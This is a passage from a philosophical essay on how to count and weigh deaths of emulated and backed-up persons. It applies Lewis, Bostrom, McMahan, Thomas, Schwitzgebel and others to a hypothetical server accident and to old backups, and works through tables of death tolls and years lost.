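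The stroke case doesn't answer this objection, because the person choosing gives up a damaged future for a better one. If the aliens offered to build a replica of a healthy woman and then kill her, with no benefit to anyone, she would presumably refuse. Walker can explain her refusal by saying that she would be giving up a token for nothing. But if that is right, much of what we fear about death happens to tokens, and a death toll of zero for the server doesn't count it.

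### A person as a series of stages

David Lewis's theory lets us count persons without choosing between types and tokens. Lewis thinks a life is made up of person-stages, which are brief slices of a person that walk, talk and think as the person does. A person is a series of stages that all have relation R to one another and that isn't part of any longer series of that kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to “Survival and Identity”*, compares persons to trains. A train is the longest string of cars coupled together, so the middle six cars of a ten-car train are not another train.

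When one person divides into two, there are two such series, and they share their early stages. Similarly, two bus routes that share their first six stops are still two routes along that stretch. So Lewis holds that two people shared the body even before the division, a view called Multiple Occupancy.

On Lewis's view there were strictly two people throughout, which seems to be the wrong number of patients going into the operating theatre. He therefore counts people at a particular time by a looser standard, on which two people count as one if they share all their stages at that time. By this standard, one patient goes in and two come out.

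Each of the hundred people scanned has 10,000 copies on the server, whose series of stages are shared up to the scan and then separate. After that, no stage of one copy has relation R to a stage of another, even while the copies are exactly alike, because what one copy thinks on Tuesday doesn't result from what another thought on Monday. There were therefore a million people, and 999,900 of them died, however long the copies had lived apart. Under Lewis's looser standard, there were only a hundred people before the scan, but the toll is the same because the copies were running separately by the time of the accident and no longer shared any stages.

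The theory also has a surprising result for group D, whose backups were ten years old when the catastrophe killed their bodies. Lewis discusses a very similar case from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, in which people insure themselves by recording their minds from time to time. After a fatal accident, technicians play the person's latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treats the recording as a fission, with two people sharing a body until it is made. One dies in the accident, and the other wakes up in the new body after a gap.

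If someone runs the backup of a man in group D, two people shared his body until the scan. One of them lived for another ten years and died in the catastrophe. The other has no stages between the scan and the day the backup starts to run. Running all 200,000 backups would therefore not bring the toll for group D below 200,000. It would mean that 200,000 more people had lived in the city than anyone thought. A decision made after the catastrophe would thus determine how many people had shared each body before the scan.

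Group C is different because its members were scanned at death. If relation R can pass through a scan, a restored resident has a single series of stages with a gap in it, so nobody has died.

Parfit objected that Lewis's theory offers little comfort to the person who dies, because that person wanted to survive and somebody else did instead. Lewis replied that the two people share every stage before the recording, and so share every thought. A shared thought can't be a wish for one of them to survive rather than the other. It can only be a wish that at least one of them survives or that both do. He thinks our ordinary desire to survive is mainly the weaker one. The man who wakes up has clearly got what he wanted, although the stronger wish has failed for him too. Someone who would be content with Leiber's insurance, or who would object only to the new body, also mainly has the weaker desire.

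This may be a good answer for someone about to enter the scanner, but it is a poor one for a man in group D on the morning of the catastrophe, who has been thinking his own thoughts for ten years. He can want himself in particular to survive, and he doesn't. Each copy on the server can also want itself in particular to survive, since the copies stopped sharing stages when they began to run separately.

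### The guest who claims the whole pie

Multiple Occupancy causes trouble when we use the number of people to decide what to do. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) imagine six friends sharing a cherry pie. The first slice gives each of them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before. They are about to take one slice each when a guest announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. She asks for the whole pie because, if Multiple Occupancy is true, a hundred people are already sitting in her chair.

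The six slices are worth 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units to someone who eats them all, or 63 in total. There are 105 people at the table, counting the guest as a hundred.

| | Everyone gets one slice | The guest gets the whole pie |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five others | 32 | 0 |
| Each of the hundred who share the guest's body | 32 | 63 |
| Total | 3,360 | 6,300 |
| Average over 105 people | 32 | 60 |

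The guest should therefore get the whole pie, whether we want to maximise total or average welfare. Briggs and Nolan print different averages, 29.52 for giving her the pie and 16 for sharing it. They get 29.52 by dividing the hundred people's gain of 3,100 units by 105, instead of dividing everyone's total enjoyment. The corrected figures support the same conclusion by a similar margin. The guest will have digested the pie before she divides, so the sum doesn't include anything that happens to her successors afterwards.

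Counting whole lives in this way could also oblige a doctor to make everybody worse off. Briggs and Nolan describe a woman near the end of a happy life and a machine that can divide her into two successors, who would be in pain and live no longer than she would have. Suppose her life would be worth 100 units undivided, and the pain takes 40 units from each successor. Each successor can count her happy past as their own, so each life is worth 60 and the total is 120. On the total view, the doctor should divide her, and then keep dividing the successors as long as the total rises, even though each of them is worse off than the woman would have been undivided.

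Many people may share a body even if no one divides. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and whose character and memories change completely every 137 years. If stages of his life more than 137 years apart don't have relation R to each other, every 137-year stretch is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people may then be present at his 300th birthday. Bill and Ted, two guests with ordinary lifespans, make no difference to the average welfare of a group that large. Someone who judges outcomes by average welfare could therefore send them to years of misery in a diamond mine to get Methuselah a birthday present. An emulation could in principle live as long as Methuselah and raise the same problem. One solution is to count any two stages as related by R if a chain of R-related stages connects them, which makes Methuselah one person all his life.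 But a person who divides infinitely often would bring the problem back.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West add another way for people to share a body. They think what counts as relation R depends partly on the attitudes and customs of the people concerned. Someone from a society that regards teletransportation as death may, just before her trip, come to regard it as travel. In that case, they say, two people step into the machine and only one of them arrives. On their view, if everyone in group B had changed their minds about scanners the week before the catastrophe, 99,000 people would have died and another 99,000, who had shared bodies with them, would have survived.

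Briggs and Nolan consider several possible solutions for someone who wants to maximise welfare. Lewis's looser standard gives the natural answer that six people are sharing the pie, but it counts people only at one time, and a welfare maximiser has to add up welfare over all times.

They find it more promising to add up the welfare of stages instead of persons. Only six stages are eating the pie, so everyone should get a slice. The dying woman's past would also count only once, and dividing her would mainly add pain. The disadvantage is that the order of events in a life may matter. J. David Velleman compares a life that begins in misery and ends in contentment with one that goes the other way. Most of us think the improving life is better, even if both contain the same good and bad moments. A defender of counting stages can reply that we are imagining the two lives wrongly, or that how well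 a stage is going depends partly on other stages of the same life.

We could also give up Multiple Occupancy and say, for example, that the guest ceases to exist when she divides and a hundred new people replace her. She is then one person at the table and gets one slice. Or we could accept that she should have the pie, because every person counts equally even if a hundred of them share one body. Or we could stop trying to maximise welfare, though Briggs and Nolan think this would be odd for anyone who had already accepted the more familiar unpleasant consequences of maximising it.

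Counting stages may not always solve the problem. Kovacs, in *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered*, argues that it does if welfare consists in pleasure but not if it consists in satisfying desires. Pleasures can have successive parts, as a headache has successive throbs, so two people who are going to separate can share the early part of a pleasure. But a desire is wholly present for as long as someone has it. Someone who wants a fresh pie wants the pie and its freshness at the same time. If the desire lasts until just after the division, each successor has a desire of their own, and these can't have shared an early part. Kovacs concludes that they must have been separate desires from the beginning. Feeding the guest would therefore satisfy a hundred desires, even though there is only one stage in her chair.

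Kovacs also considers the opposite answer, that all the successors share a single desire located in many places. On that view, giving slices of cake to 128 hungry successors would be no better than giving a slice to one person who never divided, which he finds absurd. The same objection seems to apply to the view that only the hundred types on the server count, since feeding 10,000 hungry copies of a woman would then be no better than feeding one.

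Measuring stages lets us say how much was lost on the server before we agree on how many people there were. If each destroyed copy would have run for another forty years, the accident prevented just under 40 million years of experience. But this sum assumes that two copies in exactly the same state have two experiences, which some people deny.

### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) distinguishes two views about brains in identical states. Duplication is the view that two such brains have two experiences, and Unification is the view that there is only one experience, which both brains produce. Bostrom keeps this separate from the question of how many people there are. One person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might literally share one.

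Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is about pain. If someone makes a second brain in exactly the same state as a brain in agony, Unification implies that they have added no pain to the world. It also implies that torturing a person would add no pain if a brain somewhere else already happened to be in the same states, but it is hard to believe that this coincidence could excuse the torturer.

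Such a coincidence may even be certain. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the cosmological evidence suggests, chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, every possible experience then occurs exactly once whatever we do, so nobody can ever cause or relieve pain. Unification would also undermine science. Nearly everyone who measures the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang gets about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe a few observers with faulty instruments will get 3.1. We normally trust our result because misleading ones are rare. But if we count each distinct experience only once, misleading results are as common as correct ones.

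Unification also makes our experiences depend on events that could have no effect on us. In Bostrom's example, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons exchange corresponding parts, a few at a time, until the brains have swapped all their matter. If you were one of the brains, you would seem to have ended up on the other side, though there was no moment when you moved across the table. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there can be an experience at each end of the table throughout, whichever brain we call yours.

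A better reason for doubting Duplication is that copies can be hard to count. A computer could in principle be made of falling dominoes. If someone sawed every domino in half, the left and right halves would carry out the same calculation side by side, but it would be surprising if this created a second mind. Some people conclude that there is no real answer to how many copies of an experience exist, and that the number therefore can't matter.

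Bostrom considers a similar case with copper wires, assuming that a computer running the right program is conscious. An engineer divides every wire and other component lengthwise with a thin layer of insulation, then moves the two halves apart. The signals are the same before and after. But before the insulation is added, a block in one half of a wire would send the current around it through the other half. Afterwards, each half would keep working whatever happened to the other. Bostrom thinks this independence turns one mind into two, so the second stream of experience begins when the engineer adds the insulation, not when the halves are moved apart. On the same reasoning, the sawn dominoes run two minds only if each set would keep falling correctly without the other.

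The number of experiences on the server would then depend on how its owner had built it. Some computers perform each small step twice and combine the results, so that one faulty part does no harm. Bostrom thinks such a machine has only one stream of experience, because neither set of parts performs enough of the calculation by itself. The figure of 999,900 assumes that the copies ran independently. Bostrom also argues that partial separation or unreliable components can produce a fractional number of experiences, so the number of streams that ended might not be a whole number.

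### Keeping one copy for certain

Even someone who accepts Duplication may feel that the accident did little harm while the copies were identical. Wei Dai tests this feeling with a choice in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. You learn that all of humanity is living in a simulation running as a hundred identical copies. The owners are short of money, so they can either shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing every one.

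Both options leave one copy running on average, so a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of every copy should be indifferent between them. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would agree. He uses the term "identical copy immortality" for the intuition that extra identical copies add little value and that losing them matters little as long as one remains. He doesn't know how to fit this intuition into a moral theory. If it is right, we should perhaps not mind dying in this world either, provided that exact copies of us live on in other quantum branches or other possible worlds, but few people are that unconcerned about death.

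The server accident left a hundred of the million emulations running, the same result as the safe option. The owners might instead have faced a bet with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving all the emulations and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of losing them all. The bet would also have left a hundred running on average, but most of us would prefer the accident.

This preference doesn't show that the extra copies are worthless. We may want to keep something irreplaceable from disappearing and still think that each copy counts. A zookeeper with the last hundred animals of a species would probably rather save one breeding pair than take a 2% chance of saving them all, while still thinking that the other 98 animals matter.

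One reader of Dai's post adds fifty more copies elsewhere whose survival is guaranteed. The choice between the owners' two options then seems much less important. That could be because the extra copies are worthless, or because each has value but humanity's survival no longer depends on the bet. We can separate the two explanations by asking whether it would be wrong to switch off all hundred copies for no reason while the fifty kept running. Anyone reluctant to do this seems to think that identical copies have at least some value.

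The essay *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?* makes a more developed case for ignoring extra copies. It holds that all moments of experience that feel exactly the same have a fixed total value, however many copies there are, because in a sense they happen to the same someone. We can still change how those moments continue. It is worse if half of the copies having a certain experience are about to suffer than if a tenth of them are. Doubling everything in the world changes nothing, because the proportions stay the same.

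This proposal partly answers Bostrom's argument from an infinite universe. Even if every experience occurs somewhere, our actions may still affect how often people in a given state go on to suffer, so ethics isn't pointless. The proposal also implies that the server accident did no harm while the copies were identical, because each moment that would have followed still follows, in one copy instead of 10,000.

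But proportions can improve without anybody being better off. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 copies of a woman are about to be in agony. An operator starts another 10,000 copies in the same state and gives them all a pleasant future. The proposal would count this as an improvement because the share about to suffer falls from a half to a quarter, but the same 5,000 copies suffer as much as before. This is very close to the mistake of thinking that Clive should divide to lower his average years of torture.

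### After a year apart

Dai's puzzle disappears once the copies differ, as a comment on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* points out. After a year apart, one copy of a woman may have learned the cello while another fell in love, and neither has the other's memories. Even a believer in Unification must then admit that the server held a million streams of experience and that the accident ended all but a hundred of them.

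The count is less clear for types. Walker mentions that copies will soon have different experiences, since a thousand of them can't all leave in the same cab, but he sets this aside because it doesn't tell us what they were when they first woke up. After a year, the differences are harder to ignore. We call *Hamlet* the same play although its early editions differ in many lines. A person's type must also allow for changes, or nobody would survive an ordinary year. If it allows for a year's changes in any direction, the cellist and the woman in love are still the same type, and the death toll is still zero. If a type instead divides when its copies diverge, there were a million types by the time of the accident and only a hundred afterward.

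| What we count | Lost while the copies were identical | Lost after a year apart |
|---|---|---|
| Types loose enough to include a year's differences | 0 | 0 |
| Types that divide when the copies do | 0 | 999,900 |
| Tokens, or people as Lewis defines them | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| Streams of experience, on Unification | 0 | 999,900 |
| Streams of experience, on Duplication | 999,900 | 999,900 |

A death toll of zero is hardest to defend when the copies have lived apart. If the cellist had a daughter on the server, the girl would not be comforted to hear that her mother's type was still running next door, in a copy who had never met her. After forty years apart, a toll of zero would be even harder to defend, and the type would have to be defined more loosely each year to include both copies.

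The views whose answer changes have a different problem, because the answer can change very quickly. Suppose all 10,000 copies of each person are identical at noon. At one minute past, the operator shows every copy its serial number, and a minute later the accident happens. According to Unification, there were only a hundred streams of experience before the copies saw their numbers, and an accident then would have ended none of them. By the time the accident happens there are a million, and it ends 999,900. An operator who believed in Unification and expected an accident would have a strong reason to keep the numbers hidden. It is hard to believe that so much could depend on whether the copies have seen their serial numbers, although according to Duplication just as much can depend on a layer of insulation.

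## How much is lost when an old or imperfect copy remains

The 200,000 people in group D left backups that were ten years old when the catastrophe killed their bodies. Most theories count them among the dead, along with the 200,000 in group E who left nothing. But if engineers run a woman's backup, someone wakes up with her childhood memories, her training and her sense of humour. The woman seems to have lost less than her neighbour in group E. A death toll gives every death the same weight, so it can't show this difference. To compare the two women's deaths, we need a measure of how bad a death is for the person who dies.

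### Two ways to measure a death

According to the deprivation account, death is bad for someone because it takes away good life that they would otherwise have had. Broome's comparison of a whole life with a longer one is a version of this account. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, calls it the Life Comparative Account:

loss = welfare of the whole life without this death − welfare of the life as it was

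A woman who dies with 40 good years ahead of her loses all 40, no matter how closely they would have been linked to the person she is now.

McMahan rejects this measure because it implies that death is worse for a fetus than for a young adult. He agrees with Parfit that our self-interested concern about the future should depend mainly on psychological connections, not on identity. These connections come in degrees and normally weaken over time. On McMahan's time-relative interest account, the strength of someone's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly these connections link the person now to the person who would receive it.

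Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, shows how the sum could work. Divide the lost future into periods. Let *w* be the welfare in each period and *s* the person's stake in it, from 0 for no stake to 1 for a full one. Then:

time-relative loss = *s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*w*ₙ

In Thomas's example, a doctor can save either Teddy, a newborn, or Robert, who is 20. Whoever she saves will live to 60 and gain ten units of welfare a year. On the life-comparative measure, Teddy would lose 600 units by dying and Robert 400. Thomas then supposes that a newborn has a full stake in his first three years, half a stake in the next twelve, and none after that. Teddy's loss falls to 30 × 1 + 120 × ½ + 450 × 0, or 90 units. If Robert has a full stake in his future, he still loses 400, so his death is now worse than Teddy's, as many people think it is. Thomas chose these stakes only to illustrate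 the method.

### Restoring a woman from an old backup

Suppose a woman in group D died at 45 and would otherwise have had 40 more good years. Her backup dates from when she was 35. Engineers run it soon after the catastrophe, and the emulation also has 40 good years. How much did she lose?

If the emulation is the same person, she has lost her memory of ten years and everything that depended on it, such as the Portuguese she learned at 38 and the plot of a half-written novel. She has lost no future years, and because she did live the ten she can't remember, they still count as part of her life in Broome's comparison.

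If the emulation is somebody else, and only her own future counts, she has lost all 40 years.

The time-relative account allows an answer in between. Suppose the woman who died has a connection of 0.7 to the emulation and a full stake in the 40 years she would otherwise have lived. The emulation's life is then worth 40 × 0.7, or 28 years, to her, so her loss is 12 years.

| How the emulation is related to the woman who died | Her loss |
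|---|---|
| The same person | Ten remembered years, no future ones |
| A different person, and only identity matters | 40 future years |
| A connection of 0.7, and connection is what matters | 12 future years |

If the same figures hold for everyone in group D, running all the backups reduces the group's loss from 8 million years to 2.4 million. The city's loss, which was 16 million years once groups B and C were running, falls to 10.4 million.

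The answer in the first row has the awkward consequence that the catastrophe may have left the woman better off. The emulation has the mind of a 35-year-old, and with a suitable computer it might have 50 good years ahead instead of 40. If it is the same woman, she will live ten years longer in total, which counts as a gain on the life-comparative measure. Most people would refuse to be killed on those terms, presumably because they think forgetting a decade is itself a serious loss, perhaps as bad as missing ten years of life.

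### What is arbitrary about 0.7

The result depends mostly on the figure of 0.7, which nobody has measured. Each 0.1 we add to the stake reduces the woman's loss by four years. Thomas doubts that psychological connection can be independently quantified, although we can say that one connection is stronger than another.

Thomas explains what such a number would mean. Someone has a two-thirds stake in tomorrow if, thinking only of herself, she ought to be indifferent between a three-hour headache tomorrow and a two-hour headache today. A stake of 0.7 means that the woman in group D, shortly before her death, should have been willing to endure up to seven hours of headache to spare her future emulation ten. But anyone who is unsure whether the emulation would be her will be equally unsure how to trade off the headaches, so the definition doesn't help us find the number.

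*Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice* reports studies in which participants rated the connection between two parts of their own lives. The stronger the connection, the less they discounted future money and other benefits, such as good days at work. We could ask the city's residents a similar question about themselves ten years ago, and the average answer might even be 0.7. That would measure how connected they felt, whereas a stake in Thomas's sense is about how much they ought to care. A man who despises his younger self might give a rating of 0.2 and still have good reason to care what happens to an emulation of that younger self.

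The calculation also gives the woman a full stake in 40 years of ordinary life, which McMahan would not accept, since he thinks these connections normally weaken over time. Suppose her average stake in her own next 40 years was 0.8, and her stake in the emulation's years was 70% of that, or 0.56. Her loss is then 32 minus 22.4, or 9.6 years. If she was about to change so much that her average stake in her own future was only 0.7, the same as her stake in the emulation's future, the calculation gives no loss.

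A more basic problem is that the emulation doesn't continue the last ten years of the woman's life. It remembers being 35 because its memories come from the scan, but nothing she thought or did after the scan has affected it. Similarly, the surviving copies on the server shared a past with the destroyed ones, but relation R did not connect them. So using a figure of 0.7 counts likeness from a shared past as a connection. Someone who thinks only real continuation counts should enter 0, which puts the loss back at 40 years.

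The best argument for a higher figure is a comparison with amnesia. If a blow to the head had erased the woman's last ten years of memories, she would have woken up in much the same state as the emulation, and hardly anyone would say she had lost 40 years. The cases differ because her older memories would have stayed in her head throughout the decade, while the backup was in storage. But it isn't obvious why that should matter to her if what she can remember and do afterwards is the same.

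McMahan counts two mental states as connected only if they are states of the same functioning brain matter. He thinks that someone about to be immediately replaced by a perfect replica would have no selfish reason to care about the future. He also thinks it would be rational for him to fear being tortured straight after a process that erased all his memories, beliefs and desires but left his brain conscious. On his view, an amnesiac who has lost everything still has some selfish reason to care about the future, while the woman in our example has no such reason to care about an emulation that lacks only ten years. The loss of 12 years comes from combining McMahan's formula with Parfit's broader view of which causes count.

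A single number also doesn't show what kind of loss has occurred. A damaged scan made on the day of the catastrophe might deserve 0.7 too. The old backup holds a complete person as she was at 35, while the damaged scan might produce someone who never existed before, who remembers last week but no longer enjoys music or recognises faces. Some people would choose the backup and others the scan, even though both get the same score under the formula.

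### Shriya's other backups

Eric Schwitzgebel invented Shriya, the AI person who woke from a five-month-old backup after her parachuting accident. He compares the accident to losing a life in Super Mario Bros., where the player loses some progress and returns to the last save point. Schwitzgebel (2026) discusses her again in *Strange Intelligence*, a draft paper about AI persons whose lives would be very unlike ours.

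*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* varies the age of Shriya's backup. If she couldn't afford one for ten years, technicians would restore her at 35 as she was at 25. If her last backup dated from when she was five, the child who woke up would be nothing like her and would probably grow into a very different adult. Schwitzgebel thinks this would be much more like death. On the time-relative account, Shriya's stake in the restored person might be almost 1 with the five-month-old backup and almost 0 with the one from childhood. The child may well have a wonderful life, but that life won't help the friends Shriya had at 35 or advance her work and plans.

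Other people also have to decide how to treat the restored Shriya. Suppose the original promised in July, after the backup, to give some lectures in China. The restored Shriya doesn't remember the promise and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should go if the backup was five months old, maybe not if it was five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child.

Crimes are a harder case. If the original Shriya committed one in July, the Shriya restored from the March backup might argue that she isn't guilty. If technicians had installed that backup in a second body straight away, the person in that body would not have been responsible for what the original did in July. The only difference is that the technicians waited, and it is hard to see how waiting could make her guilty.

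This is a good argument, but it proves more than she may want. It applies equally to the money the original earned in July and to a Nobel prize for work done after the backup, because someone who had been in a second body since March would have no claim to either. In Schwitzgebel's story, the restored Shriya receives the original's possessions, and she can't reasonably keep the money earned in July while disowning the crimes committed then. The argument also casts doubt on whether she is the person who died, since the person in the second body wouldn't be that person. On Lewis's view, too, one of two people remains dead when a backup is restored.

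One reader of the essay replies that the courts should punish the restored Shriya anyway. Otherwise, anyone happy to continue as a backup could use one to escape punishment, as Noonan's criminals do by dividing. The reader adds that if a criminal made many copies of herself, it might be fair to divide the sentence among them, as long as she cared about them enough for the total to deter her. Deterrence is a reason to have a rule that punishes restored backups, whoever the restored Shriya is, but it isn't evidence that she did anything wrong.

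Schwitzgebel also imagines a fire in which firefighters can rescue either you and your spouse, who are ordinary humans, or Shriya and her partner Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago. He thinks they should probably save the humans, and asks whether this changes if the backups are ten years old or date from childhood. We can put rough numbers on the three versions if we assume that everyone has 40 good years ahead and that technicians would run the backups.

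| Backups of Shriya and Alaleh | Assumed stake | Loss if they burn | Loss if the humans burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months old | 0.98 | 1.6 years | 80 years |
| Ten years old | 0.7 | 24 years | 80 years |
| From childhood | 0.05 | 76 years | 80 years |

The humans take priority in every row, but in the last row the difference is so small that the firefighters might as well save whoever is nearer the door. The number of people also matters. Three people with ten-year-old backups would lose 36 years in total, less than the 40 that one person without a backup would lose. Four would lose 48, so on this measure the firefighters should save the four.

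Schwitzgebel worries that if rescuers and health services always put irreplaceable humans first, AI persons won't have fully equal rights. Shriya would be last in every queue for as long as she had a backup. Hospitals also treat heart attacks before broken arms, arguably without making people with broken arms second-class citizens, but a patient with a broken arm today may have a heart attack next year. Shriya would also have paid for the backups herself, and that seems a poor reason not to rescue her from a fire.

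### Whether anyone can be partly dead

These cases lead Schwitzgebel to suggest that death may be a matter of degree. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his paper, he describes a choice he calls the Death Dilemma. Either we keep a sharp line between dying and surviving and accept that some deaths matter very little, or we keep the idea that death matters greatly and accept that some deaths are more deathlike than others.

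How deathlike a death is could depend on the age and accuracy of the backup, and on how much the person had changed since it was made. Schwitzgebel considers whether all that matters is how different the dead person was from their replacement. He sees a problem in the case of two duplicates who separated twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives in parallel virtual worlds. They are still very alike, but each has spent those years with different people, so the death of one may be much like an ordinary human death.

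An obvious objection is that death is all or nothing, however much of a life it cuts short. Someone murdered at 20 loses far more than someone murdered at 80, but both are equally dead. On this view, the age of Shriya's backup affects only how much she lost, and the word "loss" already describes that adequately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a definition of death that fits the objection well. An organism dies when it loses the capacity to sustain itself, and it is dead from then on, except while it has that capacity back. The entry allows that the loss may be gradual, so dying can take time, but this is different from remaining partly dead afterwards. Shriya is not an organism, but we can describe her accident in the same way. If the restored Shriya is the same person, she was completely dead for a week and then alive again, and she lost that week and five months of memories.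 This accepts the first option in Schwitzgebel's dilemma, since a complete death turns out to matter fairly little.

Someone who thinks death comes in degrees might appeal instead to a series of backups, each a little older than the last. A backup from five minutes ago seems to save Shriya, and one from when she was five seems not to. It is hard to believe a backup stops being good enough at an exact age. But the border between surviving and dying can be vague without death being a matter of degree. Similarly, if Monday's last train is delayed until one in the morning, it may be unclear whether it is a Monday train or a Tuesday train, but that doesn't make it 70% of a Monday train.

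Thomas examines two ways of making identity fit degrees of psychological connection. The first says that identity is sometimes indeterminate, and more so the weaker the connection. But then the facts about who is who don't seem to depend on the psychological facts in the right way. The second says that identity itself can be partial, because two stages of a life may share only some of their psychological parts. That would make sense of the phrase "partly dead", but Thomas warns that it relies on a highly speculative picture of the mind, which may be untenable.

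Counting partial deaths would also make the toll hard to interpret. If a connection of 0.7 meant that someone was 30% dead, group D would add 60,000 deaths once the backups were running, but we could know everything about all 200,000 people and still be unable to name the 60,000. By contrast, the fractions in group C's expected toll came from our uncertainty about whether the archives were good enough. If nobody ever ran the backups, group D's figure would go back up to 200,000, so the degree to which someone had died would depend on what engineers did years later. The size of a person's loss can depend on that without paradox. It is therefore clearer to report the deaths as whole numbers and the loss as 2.4 million years.

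### A small harm and a serious wrong

Suppose a man shoots a woman five minutes after her mind is backed up, knowing that the hospital will restore her within a week. If being restored is as good as surviving, she loses five minutes of memories and at most a week of her life. Most people would still think he had done something terrible to her.

McMahan explains why killing someone can be seriously wrong even when it takes almost nothing from him, as when a man has only a day to live and will spend it lying in bed. The killing is wrong because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person with rights. The woman likewise had a right not to be shot, and she didn't waive it by being scanned.

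This leaves open how serious the wrong is. Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, attributes to McMahan the Equal Wrongness Thesis, on which the moral objection to killing a person is equally strong however much or little the victim loses. The thesis sets aside effects on other people and any justification the killer may have. If it is true, and if the woman's death counts as a killing, shooting her was as wrong as shooting someone with no backup. Karhu argues that the thesis is false:

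1. Taking a certain amount of conscious life from someone by killing her is as wrong as taking the same amount by knocking her unconscious until she dies of something else.
2. Knocking a person out for a month is equally wrong whether that month comes at the end of her life or in the middle.
3. So killing a person who has a month to live is exactly as wrong as knocking a person out for a month in mid-life.
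4. If all killings are equally wrong, killing someone with fifty good years ahead is no worse than that.
5. This is absurd, so some killings are more wrong than others.

Someone who defends equal wrongness will probably attack the first step, because killing a person ends her existence and knocking her out doesn't. Karhu answers with a case in which you step into the road in front of a driver who is rushing to hospital for urgent treatment. He can run you over, or he can press a button that divides you into two people, one on each side of the road. If division ends a person's existence, you cease to exist either way, but pressing the button is plainly less objectionable. Karhu suggests that pressing it is wrong because it violates your bodily integrity or some similar right. A defender could reply that division is less bad because it preserves what matters in survival, but she would then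 be conceding that the wrongness of ending someone's existence depends on how bad it is for that person.

By Karhu's reasoning, the shooting is close to a violent assault if the restored woman is the victim or has what matters to her. It resembles knocking her out for a week and wiping five minutes from her memory. If the restored woman is only someone very similar, the man took 40 years from his victim. He can't know which he did, because the philosophical question is unsettled, and taking that risk with another person's life is a further reason to condemn him.

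A backup that nobody will run does not excuse a killing. Karhu imagines a drug that could bring a victim back to life, but its only owner will certainly never use it. A killer who knows this acts just as wrongly as if the drug didn't exist. Similarly, if someone attacked the city knowing that group D's backups would stay in storage, he wronged the people in group D as seriously as those in group E.

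Some people would judge the killing of copies much more leniently. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* compares deleting an emulation that has other copies to property damage at worst, since someone can restore it. On this view, deleting the last copy should count as murder because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. But society would miss little of what a recluse knows, and murdering her is just as serious. The comparison with property also fails once the emulation has lived for some time after its last backup, because restoring it would not bring back the memories and plans it has formed since then.

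*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. It discusses Emma, an imagined digital person whose developers create and delete many versions of her. A person may survive losing some memories, but the developers routinely delete entire copies. Common-sense morality holds that destroying a person usually wrongs them seriously, so the paper concludes that the developers plausibly wrong many distinct people. It adds that death could be much worse for Emma than for a typical human, because she might otherwise have lived indefinitely. Suppose an emulation with 1,000 good years ahead is destroyed, then restored from an old backup with the same prospects. If the connection between the original and the restored copy is 0.7, the original has lost 300 years, which is more than any human has ever lost by dying.

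### Deleting a backup

Schwitzgebel imagines Dr. Evil deleting Shriya's backup while she is still running. She never needs it, and nobody notices. Schwitzgebel is sure that Dr. Evil has wronged her by putting her at risk, but asks how serious the wrong is and whether it is more like assault or reckless endangerment.

If Shriya has a 1% chance of being destroyed before her next annual backup, and would then lose about 40 years instead of a few months, her expected loss from the deletion is roughly 0.4 years, or nearly five months. If she gets through the year safely, she has lost nothing. In that respect, Dr. Evil is like someone who cuts the cord of a reserve parachute that the jumper turns out not to need.

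Secrecy makes the deletion worse. Schwitzgebel suggests that Shriya may have been so willing to parachute because she had a backup. If Dr. Evil had deleted it without telling her, she would have jumped believing she risked losing five months, when she was actually risking the rest of her life. He would have interfered with her decision even if she had landed safely.

Deleting a backup after its owner's bodily death raises a different problem, which is whether the owner can still be harmed. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) has the impression that most people don't think anything can harm you once you are dead and gone. But it is uncertain whether the owners in group D are entirely gone, and Broome's measure doesn't require a time at which the deletion harms the woman who was 45.

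If a vandal deleted her backup just before engineers were going to run it, the catastrophe alone would have deprived her of 12 years, and the vandal deprived her of another 28. If nobody was ever going to run it, she lost all 40 years to the catastrophe and nothing more to the vandal, although he may still have broken a promise the archive made to her. Philosophers who think the emulation would be a stranger will say the vandal took nothing from her in either case.

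Heathwood quotes Karhu's remark that we sometimes cannot compensate the people we harm, for example when we have killed them. If the victim had a good backup, a court could order the killer to pay for a new body and years of computing time. On the stipulated figures, this would make up for 28 of the 40 years. Whether the payment would reach the victim or her successor again depends on which of them wakes up.

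### What the mourners lose

Schwitzgebel asks whether Alaleh should mourn Shriya after the parachuting accident. He thinks there is something to mourn, because five months is not trivial, but he is unsure whether to describe those months as a part of a life that was lost or merely forgotten.

A mourner's loss may be very different from the victim's. Suppose the woman who died at 45 had married six years before the catastrophe, and engineers restore her from the ten-year-old backup. She remembers every family holiday with her mother up to the age of 35, but she knows of her wedding only from photographs and doesn't know what to say to her husband. Her own loss is 12 years on the stipulated figures. Her husband has lost his marriage, while her mother may have lost rather little.

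He might also grieve for her sake, because she will never finish the novel or see the house they were building. This part of his grief responds to what she lost, so it should be smaller if the emulation goes back to writing the novel.

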